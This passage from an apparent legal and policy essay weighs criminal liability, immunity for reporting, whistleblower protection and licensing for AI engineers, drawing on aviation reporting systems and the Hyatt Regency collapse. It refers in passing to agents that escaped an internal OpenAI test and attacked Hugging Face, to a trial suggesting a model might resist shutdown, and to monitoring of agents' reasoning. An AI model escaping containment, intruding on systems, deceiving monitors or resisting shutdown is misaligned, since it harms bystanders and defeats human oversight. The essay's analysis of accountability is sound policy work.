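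The US government created the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976, partly in response. Pilots, controllers and others have sent it about two million confidential reports of mistakes and near misses. NASA runs it for the FAA because pilots would not readily confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes the names before it shares what it has learned.

The European Union's system is based on Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015. It requires many serious occurrences to be reported and protects the people who report them. The two systems set different thresholds between mistakes and punishable conduct.

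| | US Aviation Safety Reporting System | EU Regulation 376/2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | NASA | Usually the employer, which passes it to the national authority |
| Deadline | 10 days after the violation or after the person should have learned of it | 72 hours after learning of the occurrence, if reporting is compulsory |
| What is protected | Inadvertent violations | Conduct in keeping with the person's training and experience |
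| What is not protected | Deliberate violations, crimes, accidents and violations that reveal incompetence | Wilful misconduct, and "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" |
| Effect of the protection | The FAA can record a violation but imposes no fine or suspension | Employers may not punish the reporter, and states should not pursue inadvertent breaches they know of only from the report |

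The American protection from penalties also excludes anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. The European exception for disregarding an obvious risk applies only if the person also failed profoundly in their professional responsibility and either caused foreseeable damage or seriously compromised safety. A pilot who is grossly careless without realising it might therefore be protected under the American rule, if no accident follows, but not under the European one.

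Neither system protects people fully from criminal prosecution. The EU regulation leaves national criminal law in place, and NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department with the names attached. This rarely affects American pilots, because most of their mistakes are regulatory violations rather than crimes. If a new law made negligent AI testing a crime, copying NASA's rule for AI would be a serious error, because reports of carelessness would go to prosecutors. Legislators would have to write immunity for people who report into the criminal law.

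Air traffic control has the clearest counts of how reporting changes with the threat of punishment. In 2001 Denmark promised its controllers confidentiality and freedom from punishment for most mistakes they reported, and made it an offence not to report. Reports to the country's air traffic service reportedly rose from about 15 a year to 980 in the first year. In the Netherlands, controllers' reports reportedly fell by half after prosecutors charged three controllers over a 1998 near-collision on a runway at Schiphol airport. Each figure comes from one organisation with no comparison group, and Denmark combined immunity with a legal duty to report, so its increase can't be attributed to immunity alone. Still, the changes were large and closely followed the legal events, which makes them better evidence than surveys of doctors' fears.

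### Whistleblower laws for AI staff

Whistleblower laws protect a person's job but do not usually prevent prosecution for that person's own part in what they report. They therefore help a colleague who saw an engineer's false signature more than they help the engineer.

California's SB 53 includes whistleblower protections alongside its duties for frontier developers. They cover employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which would include most safety researchers but not every programmer. A developer may not punish these employees for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company about a breach of the Act, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the breach or danger exists. Large developers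 must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates.

If an employee sues, they must show that their report probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway for legitimate reasons. This protection is strong, but it covers only reports to the listed recipients, which do not include journalists or independent evaluators such as METR.

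The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect contractors as well as employees. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would cover reports of legal violations and also of failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, health or national security, so a worker would not need to identify a broken rule. Employers could not use confidentiality agreements to remove these rights. Like the senators' hacking bill, it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

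In the European Union, the general whistleblower directive of 2019 has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects workers, contractors and former staff who report internally or go directly to a public authority. They can also go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. The European Commission has opened an anonymous channel for reports about AI. But the directive protects reports of breaches, and the AI Act mostly excludes research before a model is sold, so an employee who reports a dangerous internal test might not be protected.

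### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR when it investigated the Hugging Face intrusion.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company did not publish details. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a commentary critical of the company, reports that OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation.

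The researchers disputed this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had given only one reason, the way Korbak communicated with METR, and had put nothing in writing. Korbak's post, quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), said that "talking to METR was my job". Korbak believed the real reason was months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents were thinking. Balesni said he was told he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and denied sharing the company's intellectual property. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that he called the stated reason a pretext and invited OpenAI to put any specific concerns in writing.

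In a letter published on 8 October, the three said they feared that the dismissals had discouraged their former colleagues from speaking freely. They asked OpenAI to keep working with outside evaluators and to preserve its ability to monitor its models. OpenAI replied that it agreed with those recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluation.

The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. A company must be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, and it may have good reasons not to describe those secrets. It could also use a broad confidentiality rule to remove critics. In either case, the dismissals might frighten other staff, because they can't know how to avoid being dismissed themselves if they don't know what the three did wrong.

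SB 53 would only partly protect the researchers. Korbak's internal warnings might be protected if they concerned a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. If those warnings had contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI would then have to justify it by clear and convincing evidence. Conversations with METR would probably not be protected, even though METR may understand the danger better than any official on the law's list of recipients. Adding approved independent evaluators to that list would be a simple improvement.

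The threat of prosecution played no known part in these dismissals, and fear of losing a job can keep people quiet without it. Criminal liability might help someone in the researchers' position, who could tell a manager that hiding a danger was a crime. But if an executive could go to prison because of findings like METR's, company lawyers would also have a strong reason to keep outside investigators out, unless the law required the company to admit them.

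### Liability and tests that nobody runs

Companies can avoid learning about risks as well as conceal what they know. If a developer never tests whether its model can deceive a monitor, prosecutors will find no alarming test result. The incentive not to test may be the most serious objection to liability for frontier developers, because governments and the public depend on these companies to discover what the models can do. The objection also applies to civil damages, but the threat of prison would make it stronger, particularly if the penalty rises with how much the defendant knew.

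English law can favour professionals who fail to check for a danger. Honey Rose, an optometrist, did not examine the back of a boy's eyes during a routine test and missed signs of a condition that killed him five months later. A jury convicted her of gross negligence manslaughter, but the Court of Appeal overturned the verdict in 2017. It held that there must be a serious and obvious risk of death at the time, judged by what the defendant then knew. It was not enough that a proper examination might have revealed such a risk. Griffiths points out that a professional who neglects an examination may now be less likely to be guilty than one who carries it out, learns of the danger and fails to act. An AI developer that skipped a test could make the same argument.

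A developer's incentive to avoid a test depends on what it would do with the result. A developer that would fix any serious danger it found loses little by testing, since it becomes guilty only if it learns of the danger and releases the model anyway. The incentive is strongest for a company that intends to release the model whatever the test shows, and this is the kind of company lawmakers should worry about.

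Fear of prosecution also deters careful companies from research that could produce ambiguous results. Suppose one of 200 trials suggests that a model might resist being shut down, and the researchers reasonably conclude that the trial was faulty. After a disaster, a prosecutor would show the jury that trial, and the other 199 would have little emotional effect. A cautious lawyer might therefore discourage open-ended research and approve only the tests that the rules require. The company would still have a safety programme, but it would be less likely to discover a danger that nobody had anticipated.

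The doctrine of wilful blindness is only a partial answer, because it would not cover a developer that had never thought of the danger. A duty to run listed tests works better, because skipping a test is then itself a breach and the company gains nothing by staying ignorant. For research beyond the list, legislators could bar prosecutors from using a result as evidence if the company promptly gave it to a regulator. The company would still be liable for what it did next, including releasing the model after the regulator had told it to stop.

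England has had a similar system for hospitals since October 2023. An independent body investigates patient safety incidents without assigning blame, and the law generally forbids it to disclose what witnesses tell it. The High Court can order disclosure if the interests of justice outweigh the likely harm to future investigations. This exception gives staff less certainty than absolute secrecy would, but it prevents them from hiding a serious crime by mentioning it to an investigator.

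### Whether the engineer would report

Suppose the engineer signed the form from habit and started the test, then noticed an hour later that the environment was open. Nobody else knows. A prompt report would let the company stop the model before it broke into anything, but it would also reveal the false signature.

The following figures are invented. The engineer thinks there is a 30% chance that the lapse will be discovered if they say nothing. They expect a reprimand if they report it, which they value at a loss of $20,000, and dismissal if they are caught hiding it, which they value at a loss of $200,000. If the lapse is a crime, they see a 50% chance of prosecution if they report it and a 60% chance if they are caught hiding it. They would pay $2 million to avoid prosecution.

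| Law | Expected cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence |
|---|---|---|
| No personal liability | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| Liability without protection | $1,020,000 | $420,000 |
| Liability, with immunity for prompt reporting | $20,000 | $420,000 |

An engineer who faces no personal liability has a modest reason to report a lapse. Liability without protection for those who report gives the engineer a reason to stay silent, even though hiding the lapse makes prosecution more likely if someone finds it. Reporting would be the better choice for the engineer only if the chance of discovery exceeded about 73%. If reporting brings immunity, the threat of prosecution encourages it, and the engineer has a much stronger reason to report than if there were no criminal law.

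Honest people often report mistakes even when doing so harms them, and frightened people may not weigh the consequences at all. The comparison also leaves out what happens before the mistake, when an engineer who expects immunity may check the connection less carefully. A reprimand and the limit on repeat offenders in the American aviation system would reduce that temptation. Immunity must also come with a short deadline for reporting. Aviation's ten days would be far too long, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face four days after testing resumed.

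Immunity is hardest to justify for an engineer who knew the environment was open before signing. Aviation's rules would deny that engineer immunity, which would give them a strong reason to keep quiet while the model was escaping. The oil spill rule offers a compromise. Prosecutors could not use the engineer's report as evidence against the engineer, but they could still use network logs and earlier messages that they found independently. Legislators could add a separate penalty for failing to report, as Denmark did for its air traffic controllers and Congress did for oil spills.

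Under a law with both kinds of immunity, the engineer who signed from habit could report the open connection without fear of prosecution. The careful engineer would need no immunity to report the hidden defect. The engineer who knew and the one who suspected could still be tried, but prosecutors could not use their reports against them.

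## Engineers' licences and malpractice: how far the comparison holds

Most American engineers who design buildings for the public need a licence, and a state board can revoke it for carelessness that no prosecutor would charge. Sharma wants a similar system for AI engineers. It would add a penalty between damages and prison, but it depends on conditions that frontier developers mostly don't meet yet.

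### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On the evening of 17 July 1981, two suspended walkways at the year-old Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, fell into the crowded lobby, killing 114 people and injuring at least 186.

The original drawings hung both walkways, one directly above the other, from the same steel rods. The company making the steelwork found this impractical and proposed two sets of rods, one from the ceiling to the upper walkway and another from the upper walkway to the lower one. The upper walkway's connections then had to hold up the lower walkway as well as the upper one, which doubled their load. The original design already broke the city's building code. According to Hoke (2007), a lawyer for the American Society of Civil Engineers, the revised one could bear only about 30% of the load the code required.

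Daniel Duncan, the engineer in charge of the structural work, approved the change, apparently without doing the calculations. When a technician asked about it, he said it was "basically the same as the one rod concept". Jack Gillum, the president of Duncan's firm, put his professional seal on the structural drawings without checking them or making sure anyone else had. After part of the atrium roof collapsed during construction, the owner paid the firm to check the whole atrium, and Gillum promised to look at every connection himself. The firm checked only the roof steel but reported the walkways were satisfactory.

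The county prosecutor looked for criminal negligence after the Hyatt Regency walkway collapse but gave up in late 1983 for "insufficient evidence", according to Flatland's *New Perspectives Emerge on Hyatt Regency Skywalks Collapse*. Nobody faced criminal charges (Lasky 2023, *Hyatt Regency walkway collapse*). But in November 1985 a hearing commissioner found two engineers guilty of gross negligence and misconduct (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1985), and the state licensing board then revoked their licences and the firm's certificate. A state appeals court upheld the decision in Judge Smith's 1988 opinion in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors*.

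### What an engineer's seal means

To get a licence, an American engineer typically has to earn an accredited degree, gain four years' experience and pass two exams. A licensed engineer in "responsible charge" of a project personally directs the engineering work, answers for it and seals the drawings. A professional society's code of ethics also requires its members to put public safety first.

Gillum argued that each person on the project was responsible for their own part, and that engineers customarily left steel connections to the company making them. Smith rejected both arguments. Missouri law made an engineer who sealed any of the drawings responsible for the whole engineering project, unless he attached a signed statement saying which parts he did not vouch for. Gillum had attached no such statement, and the custom could not override the statute.

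The commission defined gross negligence as conduct showing "a conscious indifference to a professional duty". This is closer to recklessness than to what criminal lawyers usually call gross negligence, because it requires a state of mind. The commission could, however, infer that state of mind from the engineers' conduct. Smith added that the board could judge their conduct as a whole and did not have to show that each lapse was grossly negligent. The board could also have disciplined them if the walkways had never fallen, and in that respect professional discipline works like an endangerment offence.

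Gillum also had to answer for Duncan's failures. Smith thought this was fair because a licence is taken away to protect the public, not to punish. The same reasoning could not justify imprisoning Gillum for what Duncan did.

Gillum's peers were more lenient than the state. A committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers wanted to expel him, but the society's board decided he was "not guilty of gross negligence" and suspended him for three years. Duncan was not a member, so the society could not discipline him. A profession that disciplines its own members therefore also needs a public body that can impose harsher penalties and discipline non-members.

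A seal can also put the blame on too few people. Robert Gordon, a lawyer for the victims, believed the hotel's owner, Hallmark, should have treated the roof collapse as a warning. The project's architect disputes this and says the owner stopped work and supported an order to examine every connection. The main lawsuit was settled, so no jury heard Gordon's case. If AI engineers had seals, executives who set an impossible schedule could similarly blame the person who signed.

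### Malpractice and the customs of a profession

Malpractice is professional negligence, which courts judge mainly by the profession's own customs. They cannot simply find a whole profession careless, the way the court in *The T.J. Hooper* found tug owners careless. Choi explains that a professional who follows a respectable minority approach has taken due care, even if most colleagues would have acted differently.

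Sharma argues that this standard would protect careful AI engineers. Juries struggle to judge technical work and may ignore expert evidence, but in a malpractice case they have to respect it. An engineer who ran the tests that competent colleagues run would have a good defence even if the model later caused harm.

The weakness of this standard is that a bad practice becomes a defence if enough people share it. Choi partly answers this objection by arguing that experts would have to describe the industry's real customs in court, which would expose poor ones, and that courts could still punish obviously unacceptable practices. He proposes compiling a list of the worst AI practices, as some organisations have begun to do for cybersecurity. Such a list would also be a good starting point for criminal law, because it is easier to agree on which practices to prohibit than on which to require.

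### Employees or professionals

Choi sees two ways the law could treat AI developers. It could continue to treat them as ordinary employees, whose employers share liability for their negligence at work. Companies would then have good reason to buy insurance and defend their staff in court, but they might also try to avoid liability by using contractors. Or the law could treat developers as professionals, who would probably need malpractice insurance. Nobody sold such insurance for AI work when Choi wrote in 2024, and insurers would have had little experience to base a price on.

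Choi doesn't think professional status necessarily requires a licence. Sharma disagrees, and expects courts to refuse to apply the professional standard without one. American courts have tended to support her view. Drawing on a 2001 investigation, *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* in Communications of the ACM reports that the courts had consistently rejected claims of computer malpractice because software engineering was not a licensed profession.

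In the Washington University Law Review, Sharma proposes a federal licensing board with equal numbers of practising and non-practising members. The board would set detailed technical and ethical standards, and tribunals would hear complaints from colleagues and the public, including victims who could not show the kind of injury a court requires.

Sharma calls criminal law "a poor tool" for holding AI companies accountable because prosecutors would have to prove the mental element. But she is mainly thinking of companies that help users commit crimes, as in Florida's investigation of OpenAI, not engineers who knowingly skip a required check.

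### The software licence that few engineers wanted

Texas tried to license software engineers in the late 1990s, and its licensing board asked two professional bodies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society, to help design an exam. In May 1999 the ACM's council opposed licensing as "premature" and unlikely to make software more reliable. In June 2000 the ACM withdrew from a joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society because it thought the committee had become too focused on licensing. According to its account in Communications of the ACM, it feared that the public would treat a licence as a guarantee of reliable software, which the field did not know how to provide.

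An ACM task force added practical objections to licensing. Candidates would first have to pass a general engineering exam that included fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. Examiners typically updated the exams every three years, too slowly for a constantly changing field. Multiple-choice questions also could not test the judgement that safety-critical work requires.

The Texas board, the IEEE Computer Society and two other engineering bodies went ahead without the ACM, and the software engineering exam began in 2013 (NSPE, *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam*, 2018). Only 81 candidates took it in its first five sittings, and NCEES, the national council that ran it, ended it after April 2019. IEEE-USA partly blamed the general exam, because many good software engineers had not studied the subjects it covered.

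Most software engineers could work without a licence, so they had little reason to spend years qualifying for one. The low numbers therefore don't prove that licensing them is a bad idea, but they do suggest that a voluntary licence for AI engineers would fail too.

### Where AI engineering differs

The table compares frontier AI with licensed professions such as structural engineering and medicine.

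| Condition | Licensed professions | Frontier AI | Could the law close the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed knowledge | Building codes and clinical guidelines | Similar methods, but few agreed safety measures | Partly, because research has to come first |
| Predictable results | Engineers can calculate loads; doctors are less certain | Nobody can calculate everything a model will do | No |
| One accountable signatory | The engineer who seals the drawings | Usually nobody | Yes |
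| Power to refuse release | An engineer can withhold the seal | A manager can ask someone else | Yes |
| Identifiable client | Usually a building owner or a patient | Millions of users, and strangers | No, but it can create a duty to the public |
| Licences for staff in industry | Most American engineers in industry are exempt | Developers' engineers work in industry | Yes |
| A licence to lose | Yes | No | Yes |

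#### Knowledge and prediction

Choi gives some reasons to expect AI developers to agree on good practice. There are relatively few developers, and their most capable models rely on similar methods. But he also points out that the US government, in its framework for managing AI risks, acknowledges a "current lack of consensus" on how to measure them.

According to Sharma, Choi has elsewhere doubted that AI engineers are ready for a professional standard, because the field is so new. Sharma replies that the field's newness is the reason to create a profession, which would force its members to develop standards. When people object that AI is an art rather than a science, she answers that doctors, accountants and lawyers say much the same about their own work. She suggests modelling the standards on the American psychiatrists' diagnostic manual, which thousands of experts spent six years preparing.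 Frontier AI changes too quickly for a process that slow, so its standards would need frequent revision.

Structures will probably remain easier to predict than AI models. Duncan could have calculated that the walkway connections were too weak before anyone made them. An engineer cannot calculate everything a new model will do, and tests cover only the situations that someone thought to include.

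Sharma's best reply is that doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly why they work. Courts could judge AI engineers, like doctors, by the care they took, and ask whether the engineers sealed the test environment and kept the monitors on.

#### Signatures and AI-written code

The law could easily require a signature. Sharma would make the person who gives final approval responsible for everything from the choice of training data to red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. But one person may not be able to vouch honestly for so much. Gillum was responsible for about ten engineers, each supervising six or seven projects, and said he could not check everything himself. A large AI project would probably be even harder for one person to check. Missouri's rule on partial disclaimers suggests a solution. Different engineers could sign for containment, monitoring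 and evaluation, while a senior person signed to confirm that the parts worked together.

AI increasingly writes the code those engineers would be signing for. Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026). In the third quarter, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024, which is too much for anyone to read with the same care.

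A legislature could make a human responsible for code written by AI by applying the rule Missouri used for engineering assistants. Missouri let unlicensed assistants do engineering work if a licensed engineer directed and checked it, and the engineer who sealed the result was responsible for the assistants' mistakes.

But the rule assumes real supervision. In Missouri, it was a misdemeanour for engineers to seal drawings they had neither prepared nor personally supervised. An AI law would have to define supervision for cases where another AI system does most of the checking. It could require a human to read the code that controls network access and monitoring, and accept automated checks for the rest. If legislators left this to professional custom, approving unread code might become the accepted standard.

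#### Refusing an employer

Sharma gives a medical example of how a licence shields staff from their managers. A doctor whose hospital wants them to see twice as many patients can refuse if this would mean giving negligent care.

An AI engineer's refusal to approve a model has much less effect if the company can ask an unlicensed colleague to sign. The law would have to forbid release without a licensed engineer's approval, and even then a company could look for a more compliant engineer. A licence also doesn't ensure that engineers will use their power to refuse. The contractors wanted the walkway drawings back quickly, and Gillum sealed them although he could have refused.

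The threat of losing a licence has to be credible. Sharma acknowledges that American medical boards are short of staff and money and often fail to enforce their standards. She suggests funding the AI board properly, opening its disciplinary process to the public and giving enforcement to a separate body such as the Federal Trade Commission.

#### Clients and strangers

Two Rice University professors observed in Communications of the ACM that companies develop most software, while civil engineers often work alone or in small firms that serve clients directly. A professional with a known client can more easily tell whose interests to protect. AI engineers may never meet the people their work affects. Hugging Face, for example, was a bystander to OpenAI's test.

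This difference matters less than it seems. The people who died in Kansas City had not hired the engineers either. Professional duties already extend beyond the client, and Sharma wants AI engineers to owe a similar duty to the public. Choi warns that some courts might find that developers owe no duty to distant victims whom nobody could have foreseen when the model came out. A statute could prevent this by stating that the duty covers people harmed by an escaped or misused model.

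#### The exemption for industry

Most engineers who work for companies don't need a licence. Missouri exempted full-time employees of manufacturers, so staff at the steel company that proposed the fatal change did not need licences and the board could not discipline them. According to Communications of the ACM, nearly all states had a similar exemption in 2001, and almost everyone who wrote safety-critical software would have fallen under it. If legislators added AI to the existing licensing laws without changing these exemptions, engineers at frontier developers would probably not need licences either.

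Closing this gap would be legally simple but politically difficult, because companies would lose the freedom to give the work to anyone they liked. Choi notes that restricting the supply of workers could also hurt a country's ability to compete in AI. To limit the damage, he suggests making it easier for people already in the field to get a licence.

Sharma's proposal also exempts research. She would license engineers who build commercial products but not those exploring the technology in laboratories, just as medical researchers in laboratories are not practising medicine. However, the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from an internal test. To prevent that kind of accident, licensing would have to cover anyone who runs a dangerous model, whether or not the public can use it.

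### Licences and prison

Even in established professions, people rarely go to jail for carelessness. In 2019 part of a Hard Rock hotel under construction in New Orleans collapsed, killing three men. A grand jury declined to indict anyone, and the district attorney said that criminal negligence "carries a much higher burden than civil negligence" (ENR's *No Grand Jury Indictment in 2019 Hard Rock Hotel Construction Collapse*). Prosecutions of British health professionals for gross negligence manslaughter are also rare.

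Under *Tendai v. Missouri State Board of Registration*, Missouri's medical board may discipline a doctor for gross or repeated negligence but not for a single act of ordinary negligence. A legislature that jailed AI engineers for ordinary negligence would therefore treat them more harshly than Missouri treats doctors, even though doctors have much clearer standards to follow.

Licensing would be most useful in cases of gross negligence, where damages seem too lenient and prison is hard to justify. A licensing board could remove a dangerous engineer from the work without proving a crime and before anyone was hurt. It would need to act faster than Missouri's board, which took more than four years to revoke the Hyatt engineers' licences, and it could suspend a licence while it investigated. A criminal offence would still be needed for people who knowingly break a basic safety rule, and licensing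 would do nothing about executives who did not need a licence.

Under licensing rules like Missouri's, an engineer who signed for the unsealed test environment knowing or suspecting that it was open could lose their licence, even if the model never escaped. An engineer who signed from habit might lose it too, as Gillum did, if a board inferred conscious indifference from the failure to check before signing. A careful engineer would keep the licence unless their signature also covered the work of a grossly negligent colleague.
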